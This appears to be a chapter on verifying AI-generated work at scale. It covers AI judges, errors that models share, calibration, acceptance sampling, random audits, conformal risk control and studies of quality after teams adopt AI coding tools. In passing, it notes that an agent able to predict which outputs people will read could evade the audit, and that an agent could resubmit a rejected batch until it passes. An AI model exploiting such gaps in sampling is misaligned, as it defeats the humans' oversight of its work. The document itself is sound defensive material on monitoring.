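Some teams use an AI model to score outputs instead of commenting on them, as StrongDM does for its scenarios. Pereira and colleagues compared an AI judge's classifications of 60 review comments with those of three expert developers. The judge matched the experts' majority on 71.7%. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 means full agreement, so the judge's disagreements may not all be mistakes.

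*A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) reports a weaker result from Meta. A judge trained on developers' feedback correctly predicted whether they had liked or disliked a review 62% of the time. Half of the 200 test reviews were liked, so guessing would have scored 50%. Developers may dislike a correct comment, so the test measures approval rather than correctness.

An AI judge can reward style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own program over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, while two other models chose Haiku's about 64% of the time. Much of this apparent favouritism was a preference for documented code, which Haiku also showed when neither program was its own. A team can test for such preferences by asking a judge to choose between two copies of the same program, one with its comments removed.

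### Three reviewers with a shared blind spot

Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of defects. If their misses are independent, the share of defects that gets past all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

Now suppose 5% of defects are invisible to all three, perhaps because the models learned the same mistaken idea about a programming library. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, so it must miss a share *x* of the other 95%, where

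0.05 + 0.95*x* = 0.20, which gives *x* ≈ 0.158.

The share that gets past all three is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³ ≈ 0.054, or 5.4%.

This is nearly seven times as much as if the reviewers erred independently, although each reviewer is as good as before. A fourth reviewer of the same kind lowers the figure only to about 5.1%, and adding more cannot bring it below 5%. To catch the remaining defects, the team needs a check without that blind spot.

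In Dong's experiment, repeated readings by one model tended to miss the same defects. One reading by GPT-5.6 Terra caught 10.7% of the defective programs, and eight readings caught 30.0%. Eight independent readings would have caught about 60%, since 1 − 0.893⁸ ≈ 0.60.

### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Using a different model for the second review reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. In one run of Song's experiment, a fresh session with the original model found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for two fresh sessions with the original model. Two independent reviewers who individually found 56 and 64 would together have found about 96. The pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so part of the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer.

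Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among AI judges that had to choose the better of two answers. They used correlation, which is 0 if one judge's errors are unrelated to another's and 1 if the two always err together. For *n* judges with an average correlation of *ρ*, the votes carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. Ten judges, made from five smaller models with two styles of question each, had an average correlation of 0.21. They were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

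The stronger models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of the questions, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. If some of the official answers were wrong, accurate judges would appear to err together on those questions, so the true correlation may be lower.

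In the earlier example of a shared blind spot, the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.21, the same as the errors of the ten smaller judges. If the correlation were 0.56 and the pattern of errors stayed the same, the blind spot would cover about 12% of defects, and slightly more than that would get past all three reviewers. This is only an illustration, because judging answers differs from finding defects and other patterns of error can produce the same correlation.

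Studies disagree on whether models from different companies make more independent errors than models from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found that using different companies made almost no difference for the strongest models. Changing the type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a judge built on a different kind of model.

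Adding weak models to a panel of AI judges can make the judges' errors more independent without making the panel more accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the errors of strong and weak judges had a correlation of only 0.07, but a majority vote of six strong and five weak judges was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

### Must a check rest on more than a model's opinion?

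AI models can share the same errors, which is the main reason to check a program by running it and observing what it does. A plausible explanation can persuade several models without changing the program's behaviour. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents, some of them instructed to attack the claim, unanimously accepted a report of a security flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, but one practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

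Dong compared an AI reviewer with automatic checks on reports of scientific results. In 49 reports, a planted fault made the report, the results file and the program's log disagree. A program that traces each number to its source caught all 49. In another 25, the same wrong value appeared in all three places, so the tracing program caught none. The AI reviewer flagged 23 of these, usually by working out the answer from the code, although two of the flags rested on wrong calculations. Rerunning the original programs caught all but four faults in the whole set. In those four, the values were so close to zero that the difference fell within the allowed rounding error.

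When output can be run, relying on a model's opinion instead is hard to justify. But many outputs can't be run, and checking those that can still requires an oracle, a way to tell whether the result is correct. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) notes that most of the defects reviewers find make code harder to maintain. Tests don't target those defects. Only a person or a model can judge whether a design is needlessly complicated or whether a report will mislead its readers.

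Data can need checking by both a program and an AI reviewer. Dong planted faults in 140 small tables of scientific measurements. A program written from the tables' documentation caught 92 and the AI reviewer caught 65, but together they caught 112. In one case, the reviewer noticed that a changed unit had made a material's average atomic radius impossibly small given the range of its atoms' radii. The reviewer missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows, which a program can detect by comparing the rows.

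Intent is harder to check because it may not be stated in anything the reviewer can read. In Dong's general-code experiment, the first three reviewers missed 57 of the defective programs in every reading. For 44 of these, two AI raters judged that the specification didn't determine the behaviour the hidden tests expected. The reviewers should have asked whoever wrote the specification. Zhong and colleagues found that human reviewers often ask such questions. Requests for explanation made up 31% of the human reviewers' comments on human-written code, while over 95% of AI comments proposed improvements or reported defects.

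A team can ask an AI reviewer to support each finding with evidence a program can check, such as an input that makes the software fail. Where possible, Dong's system uses code to verify the evidence its model cites. Objections about design or intent often have no such evidence, so a person should judge them. Rejecting every finding that lacks a failing test would remove many false alarms, but it would also remove the comments the team needed a reviewer for.

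### Calibrating an AI reviewer

To calibrate an AI reviewer, a team compares its verdicts with those of people on a sample:

1. Collect defective outputs, such as past failures and planted defects, and ordinary outputs that people have examined and found sound.
2. Run the reviewer on them with the same model, instructions and background material as in live use.
3. Calculate the share of defective outputs it flags, *r*, and the share of sound outputs it flags, *a*.
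4. Have a person examine every disagreement, since the original label may be wrong.
5. Adjust the instructions or the level of severity that counts as a flag, then measure *r* and *a* again on examples that weren't used for the adjustment.

The disagreements are worth examining because examples meant to be sound often contain faults. Dong's reviewer flagged 12 of the 74 reports meant to be free of faults, and eight of those flags identified real defects that Dong had introduced by accident. Counting all 12 as false alarms would have tripled the reviewer's apparent error rate.

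The team should report *r* and *a* separately instead of overall agreement. If 5% of outputs are defective, a reviewer that approves everything agrees with a perfect human 95% of the time. The sample also has to contain enough defects. If the reviewer catches 60 of 100, its true catch rate for defects of that kind probably lies between 50% and 70%. With only ten defects, the range would be too wide to be useful.

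Calibration also lets a team use a flawed judge to estimate how many outputs are defective. If *d* is the defective share, the judge should flag a share *f* = *dr* + (1 − *d*)*a*, and therefore

*d* = (*f* − *a*) / (*r* − *a*).

Suppose an AI judge flags 60% of defective outputs and 10% of sound ones, and it flags 14% of this month's work. The estimated defect rate is (14% − 10%) / (60% − 10%), or 8%. This estimate is valid only if the judge flags defective and sound outputs at the same rates as in the sample used to measure them, and it becomes unreliable when those two rates are close together.

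Changing a reviewer's instructions is as good a reason to recalibrate it as changing its model. When Dong added one sentence telling the reviewer to look for what the visible tests don't cover, the share of defective programs it flagged rose by 30.9 percentage points, and the share of correct programs it flagged rose by 20.7 points.

If several AI reviewers work together, you can use the same sample to find the defects they all miss. Hossain and colleagues also used 100 labelled examples at a time to choose between a plain majority vote and more elaborate rules. They ended up with the majority vote every time on eight collections of factual claims, so a more elaborate rule may not be worth building.

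### False alarms when defects are rare

Take the earlier example in which automatic checks let through 955 changes, five of them defective. Suppose an AI reviewer then reads them all and performs like GPT-5.6 Terra in Dong's general-code experiment, flagging 30% of defective changes and 16% of sound ones:

- 5 × 0.30 = 1.5 correct flags
- 950 × 0.16 = 152 false alarms

Only about one flag in 100 marks a real defect. If a person needs 20 minutes to check each flag and always recognises a real defect, checking them all takes 51 hours, or about 34 hours per defect found. Reading every change took about 127 hours per defect. The AI reviewer saves effort per defect, but the team finds only one or two of the five defects, compared with two or three when reading everything.

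The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 16% to about 0.16% for half of the flags to be correct. Catching more defects wouldn't be enough, because even a reviewer that caught all five would still raise 152 false alarms.

People may also stop taking the flags seriously. The experiments on visual search suggest that someone who has dismissed 99 flags is more likely to dismiss a real defect. Too many bad reports can even end a useful programme. *Refute-or-Promote* reports that the software project curl permanently closed its reward scheme for reporting security flaws after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

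If the AI reviewer can approve changes by itself, missed defects matter more and false alarms matter less, because a false alarm only sends a sound change to a person. In the example, the reviewer would approve about 802 changes, including 3.5 of the five defective ones on average. The defect rate among approved changes would be 0.44%, down only slightly from 0.52% before the review. With a reviewer like this, a team that wants safe automatic approvals has to rely mainly on its other checks and on limiting which changes qualify, as Meta does.

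## How many outputs should people still read, and which?

People can read outputs to catch defects before they do harm, or to estimate how many defects the unread outputs contain. Catching most of the defects in 10,000 outputs may mean reading nearly all of them, while a random sample of a few hundred can give a useful estimate. Factories faced the same choice a century ago, when they made parts faster than inspectors could examine them.

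### Inspection in factories

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories developed acceptance sampling in the 1920s. An inspector examines *n* random items from a batch and accepts the whole batch if at most *k* of them are defective. If a share *p* of a large batch is defective, the chance of acceptance is the sum, for *i* from 0 to *k*, of

(*n* choose *i*) · *p*^*i* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*).

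Suppose a team reads 50 changes from every batch of 1,000 and accepts the batch if it finds at most one defect. If it finds more, it reads the other 950 and removes the defects.

| Defective share of each batch | Chance of acceptance | Average defective share after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 0.9% |
| 3% | 56% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 28% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 3% | 0.3% |

The last column never rises much above 1.6%, because the worst batches nearly always get a full reading. This assumes that readers catch every defect. If they caught only half, they would also accept more bad batches, and batches that started with 10% defective changes would still average about 6% afterwards. The plan can also require a lot of reading. When 5% of changes are defective, the team reads an average of 735 of every 1,000.

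Acceptance sampling requires a clearly defined batch, a random sample from it, and a way to hold the batch until it is accepted or rejected. For an agent, a batch might be one week's work on one type of task with one version of the model. The team shouldn't have the agent redo a rejected batch until a sample passes, because an agent whose changes are always 5% defective would get a batch accepted within five attempts about 80% of the time. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes adapting acceptance sampling to AI output, with the level of checking set by the AI's level of autonomy, but leaves testing the idea to future work.

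Walter Shewhart, who also worked for the Bell companies, invented the control chart in 1924 to monitor a process over time. An inspector plots the defective share of regular samples and investigates when it goes outside the range that chance would explain. With an average share *p̄* and samples of *n* items, the usual limits are

*p̄* ± 3√(*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*).

If a team reads 100 random outputs a week and 5% are normally defective, the control chart's upper limit is 11.5%, so the team would investigate any week with 12 or more defects. Chance alone would produce such a week less than once every four years. But if a new model doubled the defect rate to 10%, only about 30% of weeks would have that many defects, so the team would take three or four weeks on average to detect the change. The chart works only if the process is stable to begin with and readers apply the same standard every week.

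W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who built on Shewhart's work, argued that companies should improve their processes instead of depending on inspection for quality. By the time an inspector finds a defect, the factory has already paid to make it. He also objected to acceptance sampling on mathematical grounds. If a stable process makes 5% of items defective, independently of each other, then a sample with four defects and a sample with none come from equally good batches. In the example above, the team would accept a random 28% of the batches and reject the rest.

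Deming's rule for a stable process was to inspect every item if *p* is larger than the cost of inspecting an item divided by the cost of letting a defect through, and to inspect none otherwise. This is the earlier condition for reading every output, *p·r·H* > *c*, assuming readers catch every defect (*r* = 1). He still wanted small samples taken to check whether the process had changed. Agents' work changes with the model, the instructions and the tasks, so a team can learn something from sampling a new batch.

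### What a clean sample shows

The earlier bound for random tests of a program also applies to reading outputs. If a share *p* of outputs is defective, the chance that *n* random outputs contain no defect is (1 − *p*)^*n*. So if people read *n* random outputs and find no defect, they can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*.

With 300 clean outputs, the upper bound on the defect rate is 1%, which still allows up to 1,000 defective outputs in a batch of 100,000. If seriously defective outputs occur at a rate of one in 1,000, a sample of 300 contains none 74% of the time (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74). To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, a team would need about 3,000 clean outputs, which would take 1,000 hours to read at 20 minutes each.

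The calculation also assumes that readers notice every defect. If they notice only 60%, the chance of finding a defect in each output is 0.6*p*, and the bound rises to 3/(0.6 × 300), or about 1.7%. People often miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare, so a team should plant some and measure the share that readers notice.

One defect in the sample raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*. In a sample of 300, the bounds are about 1.6% and 2.1%. Repairing the defect and then calling the sample clean would understate the defect rate, because the unread outputs haven't changed.

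The size of the batch hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, so people can learn about as much from reading 300 outputs in a batch of a million as in a batch of 10,000. But the sample has to be random. If people choose the shortest outputs, or an agent can predict which ones they will read, the bound doesn't apply to the rest.

### Spending a fixed reading budget

Suppose an AI system copies 10,000 invoices a month into a database, and the accounts department has time to compare 600 records with the originals. It could choose all 600 at random, but it can find far more errors by combining three methods:

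1. **Sort by consequence.** In 100 records, the payment is very large or the supplier's bank account has changed. A mistake here could send money to somebody who won't return it, so people read all 100.
2. **Route by uncertainty.** The AI system extracts the other 9,900 invoices three times, and a program flags the 200 for which the results disagree. People read all of these too.
3. **Sample what the routing passed.** People read 300 random records from the remaining 9,700.

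Suppose the readers find these errors:

| Group | Records | Read | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High consequence | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Flagged as uncertain | 200 | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Passed | 9,700 | 300 | 3 | 97 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 45 | 139 |

A random sample of 600 would have contained about eight errors instead of 45. The department can't use 45/600, or 7.5%, as the overall error rate, because it deliberately read the records most likely to be wrong. Each of the 300 sampled records represents about 32 records, so the estimated total is 139 errors, or about 1.4%.

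Among the 9,900 ordinary records, the routing caught 40 of an estimated 137 errors, an escape rate of 71%. This estimate is rough because three errors in 300 are compatible with an error rate between 0.2% and 2.9%. The routing may therefore have passed between 20 and 280 errors, which gives an escape rate between 33% and 88%.

Without the random sample, the department couldn't have estimated the escape rate. Suppose it had read only the 200 flagged records and found 40 errors. The other 9,700 might contain four errors (an escape rate of 9%) or 400 (91%), and the flagged records would look the same in both cases.

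People read five flagged records for every error they found, compared with 100 sampled records. To catch the most errors this month, they should therefore flag more records and sample fewer. But the sample can reveal types of error that the routing misses, such as a date the system misreads the same way all three times. If the three sampled errors all come from one supplier's new invoice layout, a program can find every other record with that layout.

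### Sampling discarded documents in lawsuits

Lawyers have long faced this problem in discovery, the process in US lawsuits by which each side must give the other the documents relevant to the case. A company may have millions of documents to search, so software ranks them by likely relevance and lawyers read only those near the top. Lawyers can then test the result by reading a random sample of the rest. The share of the sample that is relevant is called the elusion rate.

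Searchers can greatly overestimate how much they have found. In 1985, David Blair and M. E. Maron published a study of a lawsuit with about 40,000 documents. The lawyers believed their searches had found at least three quarters of the relevant ones. Blair and Maron sampled documents that the searches hadn't returned and estimated that the true share was about a fifth.

This share is called recall, and it equals one minus the escape rate:

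recall = relevant documents found / (relevant documents found + elusion rate × documents discarded).

Suppose lawyers discard 900,000 documents, read 2,000 of them at random and find 20 relevant ones. The elusion rate is 1%, so the discarded pile contains about 9,000 relevant documents. Recall is about 82% if the lawyers had already found 40,000 relevant documents, but only 25% if they had found 3,000. When few documents are relevant, a search can therefore miss most of them and still have a low elusion rate. Similarly, when an agent makes few defects, a check can miss most of them and still leave a low defect rate among unread outputs.

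A 2018 court order in a price-fixing case about chicken, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, shows how strict such a test can be. When software had ranked the documents, the order called for a sample of 2,000 documents that the software had excluded from review, 500 that reviewers had marked relevant and 500 that they had marked irrelevant. An expert then judged all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. This also measures the reviewers' mistakes, and it prevents the expert from assuming that a document is irrelevant because the software excluded it. The order described recall of around 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate search, though not proof of one.

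A team could copy the blind test by mixing flagged outputs and planted defects into the random sample it reads. It couldn't assume the same recall is acceptable, though, because a check that misses a quarter of wrong medicine doses is dangerous.

### Risk-based review of AI-written code

Recent studies of code review show how well routing selected outputs to people can work, but they measure different things. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,707 pull requests that AI agents submitted to public projects. Its model uses features available at submission, such as the number of changed lines and the file types, to predict which pull requests will be in the top fifth by number of reviews and comments. The 20% that the model ranked highest included 69% of the pull requests in that top fifth.

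The model distinguished high-effort from other pull requests correctly in about 96% of pairs when tested on later work, but in only 83% on projects it wasn't trained on. Using size alone gave 93% and 65% on the same two tests. A team should therefore test a routing model on its own work before relying on it. Dao and colleagues also found that the model missed small pull requests that looked safe but stalled because the agent couldn't handle subjective feedback.

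Review effort is also a poor substitute for risk, since a one-line permission change can need little discussion and still do great harm. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) predicts whether projects will accept a pull request and recommends using the predictions to prioritise reviews, but not to accept changes automatically. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that a wrong risk classification could let a dangerous change bypass careful review, and suggests a separate stage to check the routing decisions.

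Meta has tried risk-based approval on a much larger scale. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other changes. Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and the approval rate reached 60.31%. The researchers associate this with stable safety but don't give the earlier rates for comparison.

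These results show that Meta can merge many changes this way without an obvious rise in incidents, but not how safe the same changes would have been with human review, because RADAR selects changes that are safer to begin with. This selection effect can be large. If the riskiest 10% of changes cause 60% of incidents, as in the earlier illustration of Meta's risk model, their incident rate is about 13 times that of the other 90%, even if nobody reviews anything. The reported rates also cover all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including those it didn't merge itself. Meta's experts examined the incidents and judged that human reviewers wouldn't have caught them, but the experts already knew what had gone wrong.

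Adams and colleagues leave escape rates to future work, but a random audit could measure them. If Meta had sent 1% of the merged changes to human readers, they would have read about 3,300 changes, which would have taken about 1,100 hours at 20 minutes each. If they had found no defects, that would have put the defect rate below about 0.09%, assuming that readers noticed every defect.

People don't always have to read a change before it is merged. Meta lets some low-risk changes by human authors merge at once and has a person review them afterwards. For approved changes by automated systems, it can set a delay during which a person may still reject them. Reviewing after the merge is suitable only for changes whose faults can be undone.

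### Setting the threshold with conformal risk control

A team that routes outputs by uncertainty has to decide how uncertain an output must be before a person reads it. Conformal risk control chooses this threshold from examples. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe the general method, which a team could apply to review as follows:

1. Choose a limit *α* for the share of outputs that are both defective and unread, such as 1%.
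2. Take *n* random outputs from the agent's normal work and have people read them all.
3. For each possible threshold, count the defective outputs among them that would have gone through unread. Call this number *m*.
4. Choose the threshold that sends the fewest outputs to people while (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is at most *α*.

Suppose people have read 999 outputs and found these results:

| Share sent to people | Defects that would go through unread (*m*) | (*m* + 1)/1,000 |
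|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain 10% | 21 | 2.2% |
| Most uncertain 20% | 14 | 1.5% |
| Most uncertain 30% | 9 | 1.0% |
| Most uncertain 40% | 6 | 0.7% |

For a limit of 1%, the team sends the most uncertain 30% of outputs to people. The extra 1 in the formula counts the next output as an escaped defect. If the next output comes from the same source as the 999 examples, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. So a threshold that keeps the average risk of all 1,000 within 1% also keeps the expected risk of the next one within 1%.

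The method also works for harm of different sizes. Let *R*(*λ*) be the average loss at threshold *λ*, where a larger *λ* is stricter, and let *B* be the largest possible loss. The team then chooses the smallest *λ* for which

(*n*/(*n* + 1)) · *R*(*λ*) + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

The 1% is a share of all outputs. In the example, people don't read 70% of the outputs, so up to 1%/0.7, or about 1.4%, of the unread ones may be defective. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of examples, so a particular set can produce a threshold that is too lenient. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of growths in the gut, with a limit of 10% on the share of each growth that the system missed. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the system missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, which means that many splits exceeded 10%.

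One of the two main assumptions behind the guarantee is that the examples and the new outputs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new type of task breaks this assumption, and so does a new model that makes different mistakes. If only the mix of tasks has changed, the team can correct for this by giving more weight to examples of the tasks that have become more common. But if a new model makes new mistakes on the same tasks, people have to read a new set of examples.

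Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a worst-case bound for any kind of change. It adds up the differences between each example's distribution and the new output's. With 999 examples and losses of at most 1, a difference of 0.001 for each would raise the bound to about 100%, which guarantees nothing. The actual increase in risk may be much smaller, but the team can't tell without reading new outputs.

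The other assumption is that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. This holds if people catch every defect they read, but reading more outputs may tire them and make them miss defects they would otherwise have caught. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to such cases if the method for choosing the threshold is stable, meaning roughly that one more example would hardly change the result.

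### Measuring with the help of an AI judge

An AI judge can read every output, but its verdicts are unreliable. People's verdicts are better, but they can read only a few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two to estimate an average such as the defect rate. Let *f* be the judge's verdict on an output and *Y* the human verdict, each 1 for defective and 0 for sound. The estimate is

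average of *f* over the *N* unread outputs − average of (*f* − *Y*) over the *n* outputs that people read.

The second term measures how much the judge overstates or understates the defect rate. Suppose people read 500 random outputs and find 40 defective. The judge flags 36 of the 40 and five sound outputs, for a total of 41, or 8.2%, compared with the true 8.0%. It flags 8.6% of another 10,000 outputs, so the estimated defect rate is 8.6% − 0.2% = 8.4%.

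The 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √(variance of (*f* − *Y*)/*n* + variance of *f*/*N*).

In this example, the margin is about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the human sample alone. To reach the same precision without the judge, people would have to read nearly 1,700 outputs instead of 500.

A poor judge can make the estimate less precise. If the judge flagged 60% of defective outputs and 10% of sound ones, as in the earlier calibration example, the margin would grow to about 3.1 points. *PPI++* (2023) adapts the method to the quality of the judge's predictions so that the estimate is no less precise than one based on the human verdicts alone.

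The method works even with an inaccurate judge, as long as the outputs people read are a random sample of the same work as the unread ones. The team also shouldn't use those 500 outputs to tune the judge, because it would then perform better on them than on the rest. If the agent or its tasks change, last month's correction may be wrong for this month's output. The team can keep using the judge, but people have to read a new sample. Because the method treats the readers' verdicts as the truth, its results are less reliable when readers disagree about what counts as a defect.

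### What should readers see?

A person can read an agent's plan, the evidence that its output works, or the output itself. Reading the plan can reveal that an agent has misunderstood a request before it spends hours on the wrong thing, but not that it made a mistake in carrying out the plan. Evidence such as test results or a screenshot can reveal that mistake, but only if somebody thought to collect the right evidence. The test scores in Microsoft's experiment, for example, didn't reveal the unused libraries.

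Wang, Yang and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that agents should present evidence in forms people can judge easily, such as visual previews and interactive summaries. They point out that tests written by an AI along with its code aren't independent evidence, because a person must also check whether the tests reflect the request. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents recognised that passing tests and plausible explanations were not enough on their own and wanted a stronger connection to human verification.

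Which evidence is useful depends on what could go wrong. Reviewers in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* proposed asking for evidence specific to a change's risk and sending the change to the people responsible for that part of the project. A change to a database might come with proof that a backup restores correctly, while a change to a button needs only a picture.

In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) worked with 17 practitioners on a three-level display for large code changes. The first level gives an overview of the change and the reasons for it. The second shows the risk of each file, based partly on how rarely people have edited it, along with warnings from an AI judge. The third divides the change into the smallest pieces that can be merged separately without breaking the program or its tests. Readers can then spend most of their time on the risky pieces.

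In a follow-up survey of 43 practitioners, 63% expected the display to reduce their review effort. They rated the small pieces highest, at 3.91 out of 5, and the overview lowest, at 3.50. The respondents had only watched an animated demonstration, so the survey measures their expectations, not how many defects they would find. The researchers discarded 54 of the original 97 responses because they appeared to come from AI models.

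Wang and colleagues define the verifiability of an agent's work as how often a person's verdict on it is correct. To compare displays on this measure, a team could have several groups of readers judge the same outputs, some sound and some with planted defects, and give each group a different display. The team would then compare the groups' share of correct verdicts and the time they took. A display that doubles reading speed but halves the share of defects people catch finds no more defects per hour and lets more of them through.

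The best display also depends on why people are reading. For outputs that the routing flagged, showing the reason for the flag saves time. For the random sample, readers should see the full output and its sources, but not the AI judge's verdict until they have recorded their own. The sample is meant to find what the other checks missed, which a summary written by the same system may leave out.

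## What happens to quality and understanding when most output ships unread?

When teams adopt AI coding tools, they generally produce much more code and somewhat more finished software. Their code also tends to become more complex, and they report less stable releases. Most studies don't record whether anyone read the code, so they can't show how much of the harm comes from skipping review. In the most direct experiment on understanding, students who let an agent write their code knew less about it afterwards than students who wrote their own.

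### How much of the extra code reaches users?

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026. Records from Microsoft and GitHub showed when each developer adopted one of three kinds of tool: autocomplete that suggests code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Many developers who appear not to use AI use it privately, so the researchers compared each adopter with a similar developer in the same week one year earlier.

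The table shows the estimated output of a developer who has adopted all three, as a multiple of their output without them.

| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to work that people still do, such as reviewing pull requests and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, shows how strong this limit is. If *X* is the amount of code and *H* the human effort that follows, and both start at 1, the finished output is

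*Y* = (½·*X*⁻³ + ½·*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Raising *X* to 2.8 while *H* stays the same increases *Y* by 24%, and unlimited code would increase it by only 26%. If *H* also rises by 50%, *Y* increases by 80%.

A team that stops reviewing spends less human effort on each release, so it may release more. The study can't show whether those releases would work, because its only measures of quality are ratings and downloads. It may also understate the growth in finished software, since one release can contain more changes than before.

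Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. A growing share of the apps found almost no users. The data can't show whether these apps are worse or people need time to discover them.

The gains also vary widely between teams. CircleCI (2026) analysed nearly 28 million runs of automatic checks from September 2025. The average number of daily runs had grown by 59% in a year, but the median team's had grown by 4%. The top 5% of teams nearly doubled theirs, from 6.8 to 13.4 a day. CircleCI, which sells a service for running these checks, credits the leading teams' ability to validate code at scale. More runs don't necessarily mean more working software, because a change that fails its checks must be checked again after each repair.

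### Code complexity after projects adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured the code in 806 public projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. The researchers used settings files in each project to date its adoption of Cursor. They then compared these projects with 1,380 similar ones that never adopted it, using monthly data up to August 2025 and the difference-in-differences method.

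| Measure | Average change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +29% |
| Warnings from a code scanner | +30% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% (not significant) |
| Complexity (how hard the code is to follow) | +42% |

The averages don't show how the effects changed over time. Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but that gain was gone after two months, while the warnings and complexity remained.

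Most of the additional warnings came from the programs getting larger. After accounting for size, the researchers found no significant effect of Cursor on warnings. Complexity was still 9% higher than in comparable projects, which suggests that the code was also harder to follow.

More complex code may slow later work. The study's coefficient implies that doubling a project's complexity reduces the lines it adds in the next month by 1 − 2^(−0.718), or about 39%. The 64.5% given in the text doesn't match that coefficient. By the same calculation, the observed 42% increase in complexity would reduce new lines by about 22%, far too little to cancel the early gain. He, Miller and colleagues suspect that many developers grew frustrated with Cursor and used it less. Projects kept some of their higher speed in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings.

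The researchers didn't measure code review. Warnings and complexity increased more in projects where people who had edited the Cursor settings wrote most of the code. This supports a link with Cursor, but those projects may also have had less review. Some comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the estimates show the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice at the time. Newer agents may write simpler code, and companies with mandatory review may get different results from volunteer projects.

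### Delivery speed and stability

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveys software professionals every year about how fast they deliver software and how reliable their releases are. In its 2024 survey, AI use was associated with slower delivery and less stable releases. *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, DORA's report on its June and July 2025 survey, links AI use to faster delivery, but still to less stable releases. DORA thinks this is because teams have adapted for speed while their underlying systems haven't yet evolved to manage it safely.

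The result comes from comparing people's survey answers. In the passage RedMonk (2025) quotes, DORA expects that if two people share the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses AI more will report more instability but also better organisational performance. People who use AI more may differ in ways the survey missed. Respondents may also report less stability because their team makes more changes and so has more failures, even if each change is as safe as before.

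A later DORA report on the return on investment in AI, which Google summarised in June 2026, describes a temporary fall in productivity after adoption. @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026), a Japanese article on the report, lists the report's three explanations: teams need time to learn new methods, developers spend longer checking larger amounts of AI-written code, and testing and approval can't keep up. The report advises companies to budget for this period and expand testing and approval in advance.

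Teams may be able to reduce instability without reading more code. In *AI is an Amplifier*, a talk on DORA's research, Harvey (2026) counts code review among the bottlenecks that engineering leaders must move beyond, while also aiming to reduce instability. In that view, better automatic checks and smaller, safer releases would improve stability more than asking people to read faster. The survey is compatible with this view but doesn't test it.

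Some of the work of correcting AI output may fall on people who didn't produce it. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by Atlassian, which sells tools to software teams. The share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. These results are self-reported, and developers may have begun to measure time saved against last year's AI tools instead of against working by hand.

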